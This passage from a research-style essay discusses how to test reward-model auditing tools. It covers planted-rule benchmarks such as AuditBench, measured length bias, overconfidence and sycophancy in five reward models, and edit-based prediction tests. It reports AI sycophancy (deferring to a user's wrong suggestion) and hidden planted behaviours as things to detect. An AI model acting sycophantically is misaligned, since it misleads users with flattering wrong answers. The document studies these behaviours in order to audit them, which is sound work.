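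An overall average can hide that two tools are good at finding different behaviors, so the tool with the lower average may be the better choice for a particular behavior. In AuditBench, giving the investigator summaries of conversations that an automated auditor had already held with the model lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. But with the summaries, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its successes at identifying concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

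### Evidence from ordinary reward models

A planted-rule test can't show by itself that a tool works on ordinary reward models, just as results on DREAM5's simulated network were a poor guide to results on yeast. Biases already measured in ordinary reward models can serve as positive controls, because a tool that misses them is unlikely to find subtler ones.

Fein and colleagues measured length bias, overconfidence and sycophancy in five reward models. To test length bias, they compared an incorrect answer to a maths problem with a short and a long version of the correct answer. DeBERTa, an older model, chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer models chose it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the usual preference for length.

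This difference makes length a good control. A tool that reported "prefers longer answers" by default would be wrong about several of the newer models. A tool that relied on simple correlations would also be wrong, because Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the overcorrected models, still had a positive correlation of 0.27 between score and length on a general benchmark. The answer key should therefore specify the comparison, for example "lengthening a correct maths answer lowers its score".

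For overconfidence, all five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an expression of doubt. Because the effect has the same sign in every model, a guess could get it right, so the size of the effect is a better test of a tool. Fein and colleagues also measured whether the confidence label a reward model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high") matched whether it could identify the correct answer. They then removed the directions associated with the labels from the model's internal state. For sycophancy, they used only questions the model could answer correctly and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer suggested by the user.

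| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Confidence correlation before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 0.18 | 0.39 |

A tool that measures sycophancy should rank the five models in roughly this order, which a random ordering has a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. The last two columns show that the same intervention roughly doubled the correlation in the two Skywork-Qwen models and cut it by more than half in the two Llama models. As a harder test, a tool that explains how a reward model uses confidence should predict which models the intervention will improve before anyone applies it.

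Evaluators can create more controls by weakening a known bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes fine-tuning reward models on 1,000 edited examples to counter a preference for length, and on another 1,000 to counter a preference for vague answers. Once evaluators have used edited responses to confirm that a bias is weaker, a tool that compares the model before and after fine-tuning should report the same change.

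Finding a known bias is weaker evidence that a tool works if the tool could have learned the bias from the preference data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, searched a reward model benchmark without using any reward model. It found that apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the preferred answer to safety questions, and that length mattered in another part of the benchmark. A tool given such preference pairs might report these patterns whichever reward model it is supposed to explain. Running the tool on two models with opposite biases, using the same pairs, would show whether it does.

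*UNMASK* also shows why a negative result is hard to interpret. None of its 95 candidate patterns was statistically significant in the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions. Either that part has no such shortcuts or the method couldn't express them.

New predictions are a better test than known biases because nobody can look up the answers. Before anyone edits a response, the tool's user should write down which attributes they predict the reward model will reward or penalize, and by roughly how much. Someone else then adds each attribute to some responses, removes it from others, and makes unrelated edits of similar length as a control. The baseline investigator's predictions should be tested the same way.

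The scorecard should report how many descriptions pass each of the two edit tests and how many pass both. For one version of He and colleagues' explainer, adding the described behaviour raised the score for 65% of descriptions, and removing it lowered the score for 59%, but only 48% passed both tests. Reporting only the 65% would make the tool look about a third better than the combined result does.

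A confirmed prediction may still matter little in practice. Fein and colleagues removed the length direction and had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to maths problems. The correlation between length and score almost disappeared, but the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The most direct evidence of transfer would come from running several tools on both planted-rule models and ordinary reward models. If the tools that recover the most planted rules also make the most accurate new predictions about ordinary reward models, developers have reason to use planted-rule tests to choose between tools. With only four tools, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24, so the comparison needs more tools or several independent sets of reward models.
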